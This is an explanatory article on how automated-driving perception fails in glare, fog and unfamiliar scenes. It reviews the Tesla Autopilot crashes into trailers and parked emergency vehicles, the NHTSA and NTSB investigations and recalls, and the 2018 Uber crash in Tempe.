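# Autonomous vehicle perception failures in glare, bad weather and unusual scenes

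## How driving systems see, and how light, weather and unfamiliar objects interfere

Perception, in an automated or partly automated vehicle, means turning sensor data into a description of what objects are on the road, where they are and how they are moving. A perception failure occurs when that description omits something important or gets it wrong, and the vehicle acts on it. Sun glare, fog, airborne dust, water on a lens and objects unlike anything in a system's training data have all led to such failures. Some were fatal. Drivers have died in Teslas that ran into the sides of trailers under the company's Autopilot software, and in 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Perception can fail even when no part is broken. For example, a camera working exactly as built can still produce a white blur when the sun is low over the road.

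### From the sensor to the brakes

A driving system repeats the same steps many times a second. The sensors deliver raw data as pixels, laser points or radar echoes. Detection picks out the data that belong to an object, and classification labels the object as, for example, a "car", "pedestrian" or "traffic cone". Tracking links detections from one moment to the next to work out the object's speed and direction. Prediction estimates where the object will be over the next few seconds. Planning software then chooses a path, and a controller turns that path into steering and braking. Some newer systems use a single neural network (a program that learns its rules from examples) to do several of these jobs at once.

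Errors in perception carry over into prediction and planning. If the classifier labels a slow cyclist as a parked motorcycle, the system will predict that it stays put, and the planner will leave no room for the cyclist to swerve.

How far away a driving system can recognise an obstacle matters as much as how accurately it does so. A car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h, or 67 mph) and braking at 6 metres per second squared needs 75 metres to stop, plus 30 metres for every second before braking begins. With a one-second delay, the system must recognise a stationary obstacle from at least 105 metres away to stop in time. If it can't recognise the obstacle until it is 60 metres away, the car will hit it unless it can steer around it.

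### Who is supposed to be watching

SAE International, an engineering association, sorts driving automation into six levels by who does which part of the driving. The table gives the division as set out in ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, a safety standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022).

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Taking over when something goes wrong | Operating conditions |
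|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | A person ready to take over | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The important difference between Levels 2 and 3 is who monitors the road. A Level 2 driver-assistance system steers and controls speed, but a human must watch the road the whole time. From Level 3 upwards, an automated driving system (ADS) monitors the road. A Level 3 system may still prompt a person to take over, while a Level 4 robotaxi must reach a safe state on its own, for instance by pulling over.

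The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, uses the same levels. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a prototype meant to become an ADS counts as one, even with a safety operator at the wheel.

Level 2 systems are designed for an attentive driver, so when one misses a stopped truck, its manufacturer can argue with some justification that the driver should have seen it. That argument is limited under ISO 21448, because the standard also covers misuse that a manufacturer can reasonably foresee. One of ISO's examples is a driver who falls asleep while using a hands-free Level 2 highway assistant with known perception problems.

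Every driving system from Level 1 to Level 4 has a limited operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, light and weather in which its maker designed it to work. If that domain excludes fog, someone or something has to notice when fog arrives.

### What sunlight does to a camera

A camera lens focuses light onto a grid of pixels, and each pixel measures how much light lands on it during the exposure. Above a certain limit, the pixel saturates and its reading stops rising. A patch of sky at twice the limit and a patch at ten times the limit give the same reading, so any outline between them is lost. A shorter exposure preserves detail in the sky but loses the shaded road in electronic noise. The range of brightness between noise and saturation is the camera's dynamic range.

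*Making Dynamic Range Measurements Robust Against Flare Light*, a guide from Imatest, which sells camera-testing tools, puts the dynamic range of recent high-dynamic-range sensors at up to 150 decibels, or about 30 million to one. The complete camera has a smaller range, mainly because light bounces between the lens elements and washes out detail in dark areas. *How to deal with glare for improved perception of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that light from a point in focus, which would ideally illuminate one pixel, also reaches other pixels through reflection and scattering inside the lens and camera body, causing halos, ghost images and false colours.

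Flare makes edges much harder for software to detect because it lowers contrast and the extra light adds noise. Suppose a dark vehicle registers 10 units of brightness and the road behind it 20. If flare adds 80 units to both, they become 90 and 100. The difference is still 10 units, but it has fallen from half the background brightness to a tenth.

Ma, Willems and colleagues note in *A Reference-Free Lens-Flare-Aware Detector for Autonomous Driving* that flare can cause false positives (reports of objects that are not there) as well as missed detections. Dirt on the glass makes flare worse by scattering light before it enters the lens. Water drops bend and blur the part of the scene behind them. Wipers can clear the glass in front of a camera mounted behind the windscreen, but the camera then has to look through an extra sheet of glass, whose optical properties ISO lists among the things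 a safety analysis may have to consider.

A single camera does not measure distance directly. The software has to infer it from apparent size, perspective and movement between frames, so a washed-out outline makes an object harder to detect and its distance harder to estimate.

### The arithmetic of fog

Fog droplets scatter some of an object's light away before it reaches the camera, and they scatter daylight into the camera's line of sight. The standard optical model has a term for each effect:

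I = J·t + A(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

Here I is the brightness the camera records at a given pixel, and J is the brightness it would have recorded there in clear air. A is the atmospheric light, the brightness of the fog itself, which the model treats as uniform across the scene. The transmittance t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. It depends on d, the distance to the object in metres, and on β, the attenuation coefficient, which is measured per metre and increases as the fog thickens. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017) uses this model to add artificial fog to clear photographs of streets.

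Fog multiplies the brightness difference between neighbouring surfaces at the same distance by t. If their clear-air brightnesses are J₁ and J₂, they differ by t(J₁ − J₂) in fog, because the fog adds the same brightness to both. A black object (J = 0) seen against pure fog has brightness A(1 − t) and the background has brightness A, so the relative contrast is exactly t.

This determines the visibility range, the distance at which a dark object can just be told apart from the background. If the eye needs a contrast of 2%, the range V satisfies exp(−βV) = 0.02, so V = −ln(0.02)/β ≈ 3.912/β. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* uses a 5% threshold, which gives V ≈ 2.996/β. For the same fog, the 2% threshold gives a range about 30% longer, so a reader comparing visibility figures from different papers has to check which threshold each one uses.

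Meteorologists define fog as visibility below 1 kilometre, and *Curriculum Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data* (2019) uses the same definition. At the 5% threshold, this means a β of about 0.003 or more. *SynFog* (2024), a set of synthetic foggy images, uses β values of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02, which correspond to visibility of 600, 300 and 150 metres. The table below shows how light fades in the densest of these fogs. Its last column assumes that β is the same for a lidar's laser as for visible light.

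| Distance to object | Share of its light that reaches a camera | Share of a lidar pulse that survives the round trip |
|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 61% | 37% |
| 50 m | 37% | 14% |
| 100 m | 14% | 1.8% |
| 150 m | 5% | 0.2% |

At 105 metres, where the car in the earlier example has to start reacting, the contrast is about an eighth of what it would be in clear air. Fog like this changes most pixels in the image at once, and by much more than the small perturbations that most certificates for neural networks cover.

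The model assumes an even fog and a single value of A, which is reasonable on a grey morning but poor at night, when each headlamp lights up its own patch of fog. Dust raised by a truck is even patchier, and its particles absorb light as well as scatter it. Creating test images with the formula also requires a distance for every pixel, and *SynFog* notes that errors in outdoor distance maps leave holes and breaks in the artificial fog.

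### Lidar and radar

A lidar sends out short laser pulses and times the reflections. A pulse that comes back after 667 nanoseconds has travelled 200 metres, so the object is 100 metres away. Millions of these measurements form a three-dimensional cloud of points. Because the lidar supplies its own light, darkness and shadows across the road do not affect it.

Fog weakens a lidar pulse twice, once on the way out and once on the way back. If a share t survives one crossing, t squared survives the round trip, so the last column of the table falls much faster than the middle one. Droplets close to the sensor also reflect part of the pulse straight back, which adds returns from the fog itself to the point cloud. A dense puff of exhaust or dust can look like a solid object. A filter can remove these stray points, but one that is too aggressive will also remove the few weak points that came from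 a real object.

Car radar uses radio waves, usually at around 77 gigahertz, which have a wavelength of about 4 millimetres. Fog droplets are hundreds of times smaller than that, so they barely disturb the waves, and sun glare doesn't affect radar. Radar also measures speed directly, because a moving target shifts the frequency of the echo (the Doppler effect). These are large advantages in bad weather, but radar also has two weaknesses.

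The strength of a radar echo falls with the fourth power of distance, so doubling the range cuts the returned power to a sixteenth. How much an object reflects depends on its size, shape and material, so a pedestrian or a loose tyre gives a far fainter echo than the back of a van.

Radar also handles stationary objects poorly, less because of physics than because of how engineers process the signal. Relative to a moving car, a stopped fire engine approaches at the same speed as the road surface, the guard rail, the sign gantry and the bridge ahead. Conventional automotive radar has coarse angular resolution, especially in height, and cannot easily separate a vehicle under a bridge from the bridge. A car that braked for every such echo would be unusable and would endanger the traffic behind it, so designers have often programmed the tracking software to ignore stationary returns unless another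 sensor confirms them.

The sensors' overall performance is hard to reduce to a number. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021), a survey, rates how much rain, fog, snow, strong light and dirt affect each type of sensor. Its "moderate" grade covers different quantities: it can mean perception errors up to 30% of the time, noise in up to 30% of a lidar's points, or distortion in up to 30% of a camera's pixels. A car may cope well with noise in a third of its lidar points if they are scattered, but badly if they all fall on a pedestrian. The ratings are useful for a rough ranking, but they are not failure rates.

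Combining sensors helps most when they fail for different reasons, and less when the software requires them to agree. For example, when a stopped truck is in front of a low sun, the camera image may be washed out while the radar tracker has discarded the truck's echo as background. Either sensor might have been enough by itself if the designers had combined them differently.

### Objects outside the training data

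The software can still go wrong in clear air and good light. A classifier learns from labelled examples and usually has a fixed list of labels. If the input shows an overturned lorry, a person in a costume or a tree trunk on a trailer, the classifier can only assign a label from that list or report no object. Researchers call such an unfamiliar input "out-of-distribution". The classifier's confidence score is a poor safeguard because it can be high even for an input that resembles nothing in the training data.

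Lidar offers some protection against unfamiliar objects because a solid obstacle returns points even when the system can't classify it, and the planner can avoid driving through those points. But the system still has to determine whether the object is worth braking for. A plastic bag may occupy the same volume as a concrete block, but only the block justifies an emergency stop on a motorway.

### Three kinds of failure

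It helps to ask of every crash at which point the information about the object was lost.

In a sensing failure, the sensor does not register the object because the camera's pixels are saturated or the laser pulse comes back too faint to measure. Better classification software cannot fix this, because the data contain nothing to classify. The remedy is a different sensor, a cleaner lens or a lower speed.

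In an interpretation failure, the object is in the sensor data but the software misinterprets it by assigning the wrong label, predicting the wrong movement or discarding a valid echo as background. Ignoring the radar return from a parked fire engine is an interpretation failure, although people often describe it as the radar "not seeing" the vehicle.

In a failure of degradation detection, the system does not detect that its sensing is impaired, so it neither slows down nor warns the driver. This usually happens on top of a sensing failure and turns a difficulty into a crash. It is hard to prevent because the system can output the same empty list of obstacles whether the road is clear or the sensors cannot detect what is on it.

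The boundary between sensing and interpretation is not always clear. In thick fog, an object may appear in the image with a contrast of 3%, which one algorithm would detect and another would miss. Investigators can often tell a sensing failure from an interpretation failure only if the vehicle stored the raw images, not just the software's list of detected objects.

Engineers have been working for some time on ways to detect when sensor data is degraded. *Let the sunshine in* (2020) describes a sun glare detector for car cameras that combines classical image processing with a neural network, which takes in the context of the whole image. No public set of glare images existed, so the researchers made one. In *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, Sezgin, Vriesman and colleagues (2023) recorded radar, lidar and camera signals from a test vehicle in artificial rain and fog, by day and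 by night, in a facility where they could repeat the same weather exactly. From these measurements they developed a method that detects degradation, locates the affected part of the data and estimates how severe it is. Location matters because losing sight of part of the road is more dangerous than losing sight of part of the sky. Repeatable conditions strengthen the experiment but also limit it, since real weather changes from minute to minute and often combines spray, dirt and low sun.

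The detector also has to avoid false alarms. A robotaxi that stops for every patch of mist blocks traffic, and a driver whose Level 2 system gives a warning at every sunset will learn to ignore the warnings.

### Triggering conditions

ISO 21448 provides the vocabulary for accidents in which nothing has broken. The older ISO 26262 series of standards covers faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems, such as a dead circuit or a software bug, and assumes that the intended function is safe as long as it works. ISO 21448 does not make that assumption and covers hazards from systems without such faults. A separate standard covers attacks on a vehicle's security.

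ISO defines a triggering condition as a specific condition of a scenario that initiates a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour, or to an inability to prevent, detect or mitigate foreseeable misuse. The condition activates an existing weakness in the system. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes. The circumstance that led to the mistake is the triggering condition, and the standard calls the low accuracy of the perception a performance insufficiency. Similarly, in glare, the sun triggers the failure, but the manufacturer is responsible for the camera's limited dynamic range and the software's response to it.

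Sometimes the weakness is in the specification instead. If the specification omits an uncommon road sign, the system may meet it in full and still get the sign wrong. The standard also uses the term "multiple-point functional insufficiency" for cases like the truck in front of the low sun, where the danger arises only because the weaknesses of several components coincide.

ISO describes a fallback in which the driver or the system takes over the driving or brings the vehicle to a state of reduced risk. The fallback is a response to a failure, a detected insufficiency or a detected hazard. One of ISO's examples is a sensor blocked by ice, but the fallback never starts if the car has no means of detecting the ice.

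ISO 21448 describes how to argue that a system is safe but doesn't set a threshold for acceptable risk. Its sample criterion is one accident per X kilometres, with X derived from traffic statistics. So two manufacturers can both follow the standard and build systems that behave quite differently in fog.

### Who investigates in the United States

NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation reviews complaints from owners and information from manufacturers, police and the press, and it needs no fixed number of complaints to start a case. Most investigations begin with a preliminary evaluation. According to an older set of NHTSA slides, the agency sends the manufacturer a request for information, studies the answer, and then closes the case, obtains a recall or upgrades the case to an engineering analysis. The engineering analysis is a detailed technical study that can also end in a recall. NHTSA's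 *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* gives targets of eight months for a preliminary evaluation and 18 months for an engineering analysis, while the older slides gave four and 12. A recall query, another type of defect investigation, also has a target of eight months. When a driving system is recalled, the remedy may be a software update that the car downloads overnight.

To find cases early, NHTSA relies on its Standing General Order, first issued in 2021 and last updated in a version that took effect on June 16, 2025. The order requires named companies to report certain crashes on public roads if a Level 2 system or an ADS was engaged at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. A company must report within five days of learning of the crash if someone died or went to hospital, if a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or if an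 air bag deployed. The five-day deadline also applies to ADS crashes in which a vehicle was towed. Companies report less serious ADS crashes with property damage monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the ADS vehicle was the only one involved or was the striking vehicle.

The 30-second window exists because control may pass between the driver and the system just before impact, and because a driver may be confused about whether the system is on. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a May notice that describes the order as an early-warning mechanism, NHTSA decided to keep the order in its present form and said it plans to write it into regulation. The agency expects about 3,700 Level 2 reports and 5,400 ADS reports a year. The reports don't include the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate.

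The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent federal agency that, by its own description, determines probable causes and issues safety recommendations. It cannot order a recall or impose a rule. Under its governing statute, which OpenJurist reprints, it investigates only the highway accidents it selects. Its investigators gather facts at the scene, analyse them, and submit a final report for the Board to accept, although NTSB's *The Investigative Process* notes that these phases overlap. The Board can admit a manufacturer as a party to the investigation for its technical expertise, which gives investigators access to people who can decode the vehicle's data. A highway investigation usually takes 12 to 24 months, according to NTSB's *Highway Accident*, so a manufacturer may have changed the software several times before the cause is public.

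## Tesla Autopilot, crossing trailers and parked emergency vehicles

Autopilot is Tesla's Level 2 driver-assistance package. Its main parts are adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and brakes for slower traffic, and Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Since 2016, cars using Autopilot have repeatedly driven into the sides of trailers crossing the road and into parked police cars, ambulances and fire engines. In many of these crashes, a person looking ahead would have seen the obstacle several seconds before impact.

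### Williston, Florida, 2016

At 4:36 p.m. on 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was heading east on US Highway 27A near Williston at 74 mph with Autopilot on. A truck coming the other way turned left across its path. Neither the Tesla's driver nor the car braked, and the car hit the side of the semitrailer and passed underneath. The impact tore off the car's roof and killed its driver.

Tesla wrote in a blog post, quoted at length by The Next Web (2016), that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed "the white side of the tractor trailer against a brightly lit sky". DW's *Tesla admits first self-driving auto fatality* (2016) reported this as the camera failing to distinguish the trailer from the sky. On that account, the Williston crash was a sensing failure caused by the light.

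The official investigation, NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), suggests that sun glare was not the cause. The day was clear and the road dry. The sun was high and behind the car, so it was not shining into a forward-facing camera, and a witness who had been driving behind the truck told investigators that glare was not a problem.

That rules out glare in the strict sense, but Tesla's claim was about contrast. The truck was turning south, so the side of the trailer that faced the car also faced the afternoon sun, and a sunlit white panel can be nearly as bright as the sky behind it. Nobody can check whether the trailer was, because none of the camera images that investigators recovered from the car's memory card showed the crash.

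NTSB established that Tesla had designed the collision warning and automatic emergency braking to recognise slow, stopped or braking vehicles ahead of the Tesla in its own lane. The cruise control could also brake for an object that the software could not classify as a vehicle, but only if both the camera and the radar detected it. The car's records contain no sign that it detected the trailer, either as a moving hazard or as a stationary object. NTSB concluded that the system was "not designed to, and did not, identify the truck crossing the car's path".

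Other manufacturers' cars had the same limitation. In its own defect investigation, NHTSA asked a dozen manufacturers and several suppliers about their emergency braking. None claimed that its systems, up to the 2016 model year, would brake for crossing traffic. The agency also tested a Model S and a Mercedes C300 on a track. The Tesla avoided most rear-end collisions, but neither car responded effectively to a vehicle crossing straight ahead or turning left across its path. These failures occurred on a test track, so the limitation was not specific to the sky conditions at Williston. NHTSA closed the case in January 2017 without identifying a defect, because it found no incident in which the systems failed to perform as designed.

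The evidence favours the NTSB's account. Tesla had not designed the car to respond reliably to crossing traffic, whatever the light. The pale trailer may have been harder for the camera to detect against a pale sky, and the cruise control might have braked if the camera and the radar had both registered the trailer. But in ISO 21448 terms, the weakness lay in the specification at least as much as in the accuracy of perception.

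The Tesla's driver was supposed to cover that gap, but he did not respond. Based on the shape of the road, NTSB calculated that the two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other and respond. The Tesla driver's last action was to set the cruise speed to 74 mph, 1 minute and 51 seconds before the impact. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and in that time the car sensed his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

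Tesla measured drivers' attention by the slight turning force their hands exert on the steering wheel. The NTSB called this a poor substitute for monitoring attention itself, because driving is a visual task and a person can hold the wheel while looking at something else. The car had also let the driver use Autopilot on US-27A, which has side roads and driveways. Tesla's owner's manual reserved Autosteer for highways and limited-access roads, which have no crossing traffic. The software had data on the type of road, but drivers could switch Autosteer on wherever it detected lane markings.

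The NTSB found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. It said Autopilot's design contributed by letting the car driver disengage for so long. It asked Tesla and five other manufacturers to restrict their Level 2 systems to the conditions they were designed for, in effect enforcing the operational design domain in software, and to find a better way of sensing whether the driver is paying attention.

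By then Tesla had changed the warnings in a September 2016 update. The first alert now came after two minutes without hands on the wheel at speeds above 45 mph with no car ahead, or after three minutes behind another car. After three ignored rounds of alerts, Autosteer switched off for an hour or until the driver restarted the car. Drivers could still use Autosteer on any road with adequate lane markings.

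### Delray Beach and Warrenton

On 1 March 2019 a Tesla Model 3 was travelling south on US Highway 441 in Delray Beach, Florida, when a truck pulled out of a farm's private access road to cross the southbound lanes. The car struck the semitrailer, and the car's driver died. NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020) reports that Autopilot was on, based on the car's data. Quartz's *Investigators found Autopilot was engaged in a Tesla crash in Florida* reports that the car was travelling at about 68 mph and that the impact sheared off its roof, as at Williston.

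The NTSB puts the crash at 6:17 a.m., and the sun rises over Delray Beach at about 6:45 at that time of year. The car therefore hit the trailer in twilight, with no brightly lit sky behind it. This shows that a Tesla could miss a crossing trailer even without a bright sky, whatever part the light played in the 2016 crash.

The Williston car had a radar and a single forward camera for Autopilot. The 2018 Model 3 had a forward radar and eight cameras, with image software developed by Tesla. Drivers could still use Autopilot on roads with crossing traffic, although the NTSB had asked for a restriction 18 months earlier.

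The driver had switched Autopilot on only about ten seconds before the crash, and *Latest Fatal Tesla Crash Involves Autopilot System* (Levin, 2019) reported from the preliminary findings that he apparently did not steer in the last eight. Long habituation during the trip can't explain this, though it might at Williston. A hands-off alert on the 2016 timings would have come almost two minutes too late.

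A third fatal crash of this kind happened in July 2023 near Warrenton, Virginia, when a 2023 Model Y on a rural highway with cross traffic struck the side of a turning tractor-trailer. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), an attentive driver could have seen the truck in time to avoid the collision.

### Parked emergency vehicles

The Warrenton crash entered the federal record through an investigation that began with stopped emergency vehicles. NHTSA opened it in August 2021, after Teslas with Autopilot on had run into such vehicles. According to the technology site Digital Trends, the case started with 11 crashes and covered about 765,000 cars. Warning lights, flares or cones made the scenes hard to overlook. NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* describes a mild crash of this kind, in which a Tesla on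 Autopilot drove into an unoccupied fire truck at about 31 mph and its driver reported no injuries.

In 2022, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA22002). The emergency-scene crashes it had examined by then all happened on controlled-access highways, so misuse on unsuitable roads, a major factor at Williston, does not explain them. In the crashes with video, NHTSA found that a driver could have seen the scene an average of 8 seconds before impact, which is 240 metres away at 30 metres per second.

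Automatic emergency braking intervened in about half of these collisions, so those cars had detected an obstacle before impact, but too late to avoid hitting it. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact, which left the driver no time to react.

In the eleven crashes with more detailed data, no driver took evasive action between two and five seconds before impact. Yet all eleven cars had recorded hands on the wheel, so the drivers were mostly meeting the monitoring system's requirements.

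NHTSA then widened the analysis beyond emergency vehicles to 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. It set aside 489 of them because there was too little data, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was otherwise irrelevant. In 145 of the remaining 467, the car lost its grip on a wet or slippery road. In another 111, the driver had apparently switched off Autosteer by accident while the cruise control stayed on. In the other 211, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, an object or a person in its path. These 211 crashes, which killed 14 people, are the ones relevant to perception.

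For 109 of them, NHTSA had enough data to work out how long the hazard had been in view of an attentive driver.

| Time in view before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

The car in the earlier stopping example needed 105 metres to react and stop, a distance it covers in 3.5 seconds without braking. By that measure, the 59 drivers with five seconds or more could have stopped without great skill. But in 135 crashes where NHTSA could reconstruct the driver's response, 82% of the drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before the impact, and 78% steered equally late or not at all.

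These percentages cover only crashes, so they mostly leave out drivers who looked up in time. They don't measure how many Autopilot users are inattentive at a given moment, or how often Autopilot stops correctly for a parked vehicle. The crash count is also incomplete because, for the most part, Tesla learns of a crash automatically only when an air bag or similar explosive device fires. NHTSA notes that air bags deploy in just 18% of the crashes that US police report.

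The analysis explains less about why the cars failed to react. NHTSA refers to circumstances outside Autopilot's ability to detect and respond, but does not describe how the software interpreted each obstacle. The visibility times allow a guess, because the agency worked partly from the cars' own camera footage. If a parked truck is visible in that footage for five seconds, the camera captured it and the software failed to interpret it correctly. Discarded radar echoes from stationary objects could also have contributed in the older cars. Tesla has since removed the radar, and NHTSA describes the company's Full Self-Driving software as relying exclusively on cameras.

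### Flashing lights and object detectors

*PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the flashing lights on emergency vehicles disturb object detectors. A detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a confidence score between 0 and 1. The rest of the system ignores boxes that score below some threshold, so it treats a low-scoring object as if it were not there.

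The researchers mounted a blue and red light bar, bought online, on a white Honda Civic and filmed it with the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3, for 15 seconds with the lights off and 15 seconds with them on. They then ran the footage through four widely used detectors: YOLOv9, SSD, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN. The confidence scores stayed above 0.9 with the lights off but fluctuated with them on, dropping below 0.4 for YOLOv9, SSD and Faster R-CNN. In one pair of frames, SSD's confidence score for the car fell from 0.98 to 0.03.

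Footage from six other driver-assistance cameras and a smartphone showed broadly the same effect. To link the effect to the lights, the researchers measured how often the detectors' confidence scores rose and fell. All four detectors' scores did so about 1.3 times a second, the same frequency that a light sensor recorded from the same lamp in a laboratory.

The size of the effect depended heavily on the conditions:

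- Darkness made it much worse. With the phone camera five metres from the car, Faster R-CNN's lowest score was 0.95 in bright daylight and 0.59 in the dark.
- The type of lamp mattered. Across seven flash patterns from a blue lamp, Faster R-CNN still found the car in about 90% of frames at a strict threshold of 0.9. With a red and blue lamp, a fifth of its scores were below 0.4.
- Distance cut both ways. Scores were best at 10 metres and fell off towards 3 metres, where the lights flooded the image, and towards 30 metres, where they hid a car that now filled less than 1% of the frame.

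Feldman and colleagues added three common object trackers to Faster R-CNN, but none of them made up for the lost detections.

The effect is real, and the matching frequencies are good evidence that the lights cause it. The evidence that it explains the Tesla crashes is much weaker. The researchers had no access to Tesla's detectors and acknowledge that their results may not apply to them. Their camera was never more than 30 metres from the target in the distance tests, while a car at motorway speed has to recognise a parked vehicle from more than 100 metres away.

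At 1.3 flashes a second, a scene in view for 8 seconds goes through about ten cycles, and the score recovers in each. A system that kept a vehicle in memory for even one second would have had several chances to brake. The lights could well delay a reaction, but this evidence suggests they would prevent one altogether only in combination with some other weakness.

When the researchers reported their findings, NHTSA replied that it knew of some driver-assistance systems that had not responded appropriately to flashing emergency lights. Tesla thanked them and answered that "adversarial modifications to the environment" were not covered by its reward program for reporting security flaws. That phrase is a poor description of a police car with its lights on, although the paper also discusses attackers who might use such lights on purpose.

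The same researchers tried to fix the problem with four existing programs for removing lens flare. These did little for the detectors, and three of them added 40 milliseconds or more per frame, too slow for live driving. So the researchers added artificial flashing lights to about 27,500 night-time street photographs, retrained the detectors on them, and built a faster filter to clean each frame first. With both changes, Faster R-CNN's average confidence on real videos of emergency vehicles rose from 0.63 to 0.81. Retraining alone raised it to 0.80, which suggests that this detector had simply seen too few such scenes. YOLOv3, an older version of YOLO, needed both changes to get from 0.50 to 0.71, and SSD barely improved. The tests measured confidence only for vehicles that were present and did not count false alarms.

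### The 2023 recall and what came after

The federal remedy addressed the driver's attention and did not change detection. On 12 December 2023, after discussions with NHTSA, Tesla filed recall 23V-838, which covered every model it had built with any version of Autopilot, a total of 2,031,220 cars in the United States. In the filing, Tesla accepted that Autopilot's controls might, in certain circumstances, be insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision. According to Digital Trends, Tesla did not agree with the agency's analysis but recalled the cars voluntarily.

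NHTSA compared Autopilot with other manufacturers' Level 2 systems and called Tesla an industry outlier for combining weak driver monitoring with few restrictions on the system's use. It also objected that when a driver nudged the wheel to correct the car's course, Autopilot resisted and then switched Autosteer off, whereas the rival systems the agency tested allowed the correction and then resumed by themselves. Drivers soon learn from this to leave the wheel alone. The agency also thought the name "Autopilot" encouraged people to trust the system too much.

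Tesla delivered the remedy as an over-the-air software update. It made the visual alerts more prominent, simplified switching Autosteer on and off, added checks on the driver, and allowed the car to suspend Autosteer for people who repeatedly failed to pay attention. There is a case for starting with the driver, because no Level 2 system detects everything, and drivers may pay less attention to the road when the system rarely misses a parked truck than when it misses one every week. But the update can work only if the alerts bring the driver's eyes back to the road in time, and it does not improve the car's ability to recognise a fire engine.

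In April 2024, when NHTSA closed EA22002, it opened a recall query, RQ24009, to examine whether the update was an adequate remedy. It cited crashes involving cars that already had the update, as well as its own tests of updated cars. A chronology that Digital Trends published in October 2026 lists the opening of the query but no outcome.

Another crash prompted that chronology. Just before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, where highway patrol officers were dealing with an earlier fatal accident behind cones, flares and emergency lights. It hit a parked patrol car and seriously injured the two officers inside. The 22-year-old driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving engaged. Full Self-Driving is a separate Tesla product, more capable than Autopilot but still a Level 2 system.

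The main evidence that the software was driving is the driver's statement. Investigators had not confirmed it when Digital Trends reported the crash, and the highway patrol had not released the car's model or software version. A driver who has just hit a police car has an obvious reason to blame the software, so the car's data logs will be better evidence than his statement. If the system was on shortly before the impact, Tesla will probably have to report the crash under NHTSA's standing order.

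## The Uber test car in Tempe, 2018

Little is publicly known about how Tesla's software interpreted the trailers and fire engines its cars hit. The crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 is much better documented, because Uber gave investigators the car's data and a playback of what its sensors had registered. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs how the software classified her, what path it predicted for her and what action it selected, often at intervals of less than a second.

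The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own experimental automated driving system. It had a roof-mounted lidar with a range of over 100 metres, eight radars and eleven cameras, and it could drive itself only on routes that Uber had mapped in advance. The NTSB says the system was intended to be Level 4. But during tests Uber relied on an operator to watch the road constantly and take over in an emergency, so in practice the operator had the duties of a Level 2 driver.

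At 9:58 p.m. the car was heading north on Mill Avenue in the right lane, at about the speed limit of 45 mph. The ADS had been driving for 19 minutes. Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road from the median, at a place with no crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph and she died at the scene. It was the first fatal crash involving a test vehicle controlled by a developmental ADS, according to NTSB's *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021).

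The ADS reported no sensor or system fault during the trip, which makes Tempe a clear example of the accidents that ISO 21448 addresses.

### The last six seconds

The software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian or a bicycle, or as "other" if it could not identify the object. The table is based on the NTSB's reconstruction.

| Time to impact | Speed | Label | Predicted path | What the system did |
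|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44.3 mph | Vehicle (from radar) | None; not in the car's way | Detected her for the first time and estimated her speed |
| 5.2 s | 44.6 mph | Other (from lidar) | Stationary; not in the car's way | Treated her as a new object |
| 4.2 s | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Stationary; not in the car's way | Started again without a history |
| 3.9 s | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | Kept its course |
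| 3.8 to 2.7 s | 44.7 mph | Alternated between vehicle and other | Alternated between stationary and along the left lane | Dropped her history at each change |
| 2.6 s | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Stationary; not in the car's way | Started again without a history |
| 2.5 s | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left | Kept its course |
| 1.5 s | 43.8 mph | Other | Stationary; partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her on the right |
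| 1.2 s | 43.2 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane and fully in its way | Found the steering plan impossible, recognised an emergency and held back its braking |
| 0.2 s | 40.5 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane and fully in its way | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 s | 39.0 mph | – | – | Switched off when the operator turned the wheel |

The car slowed slightly from about 1.5 seconds before impact because its route included a right turn at the next junction, not because of Herzberg. The operator first braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

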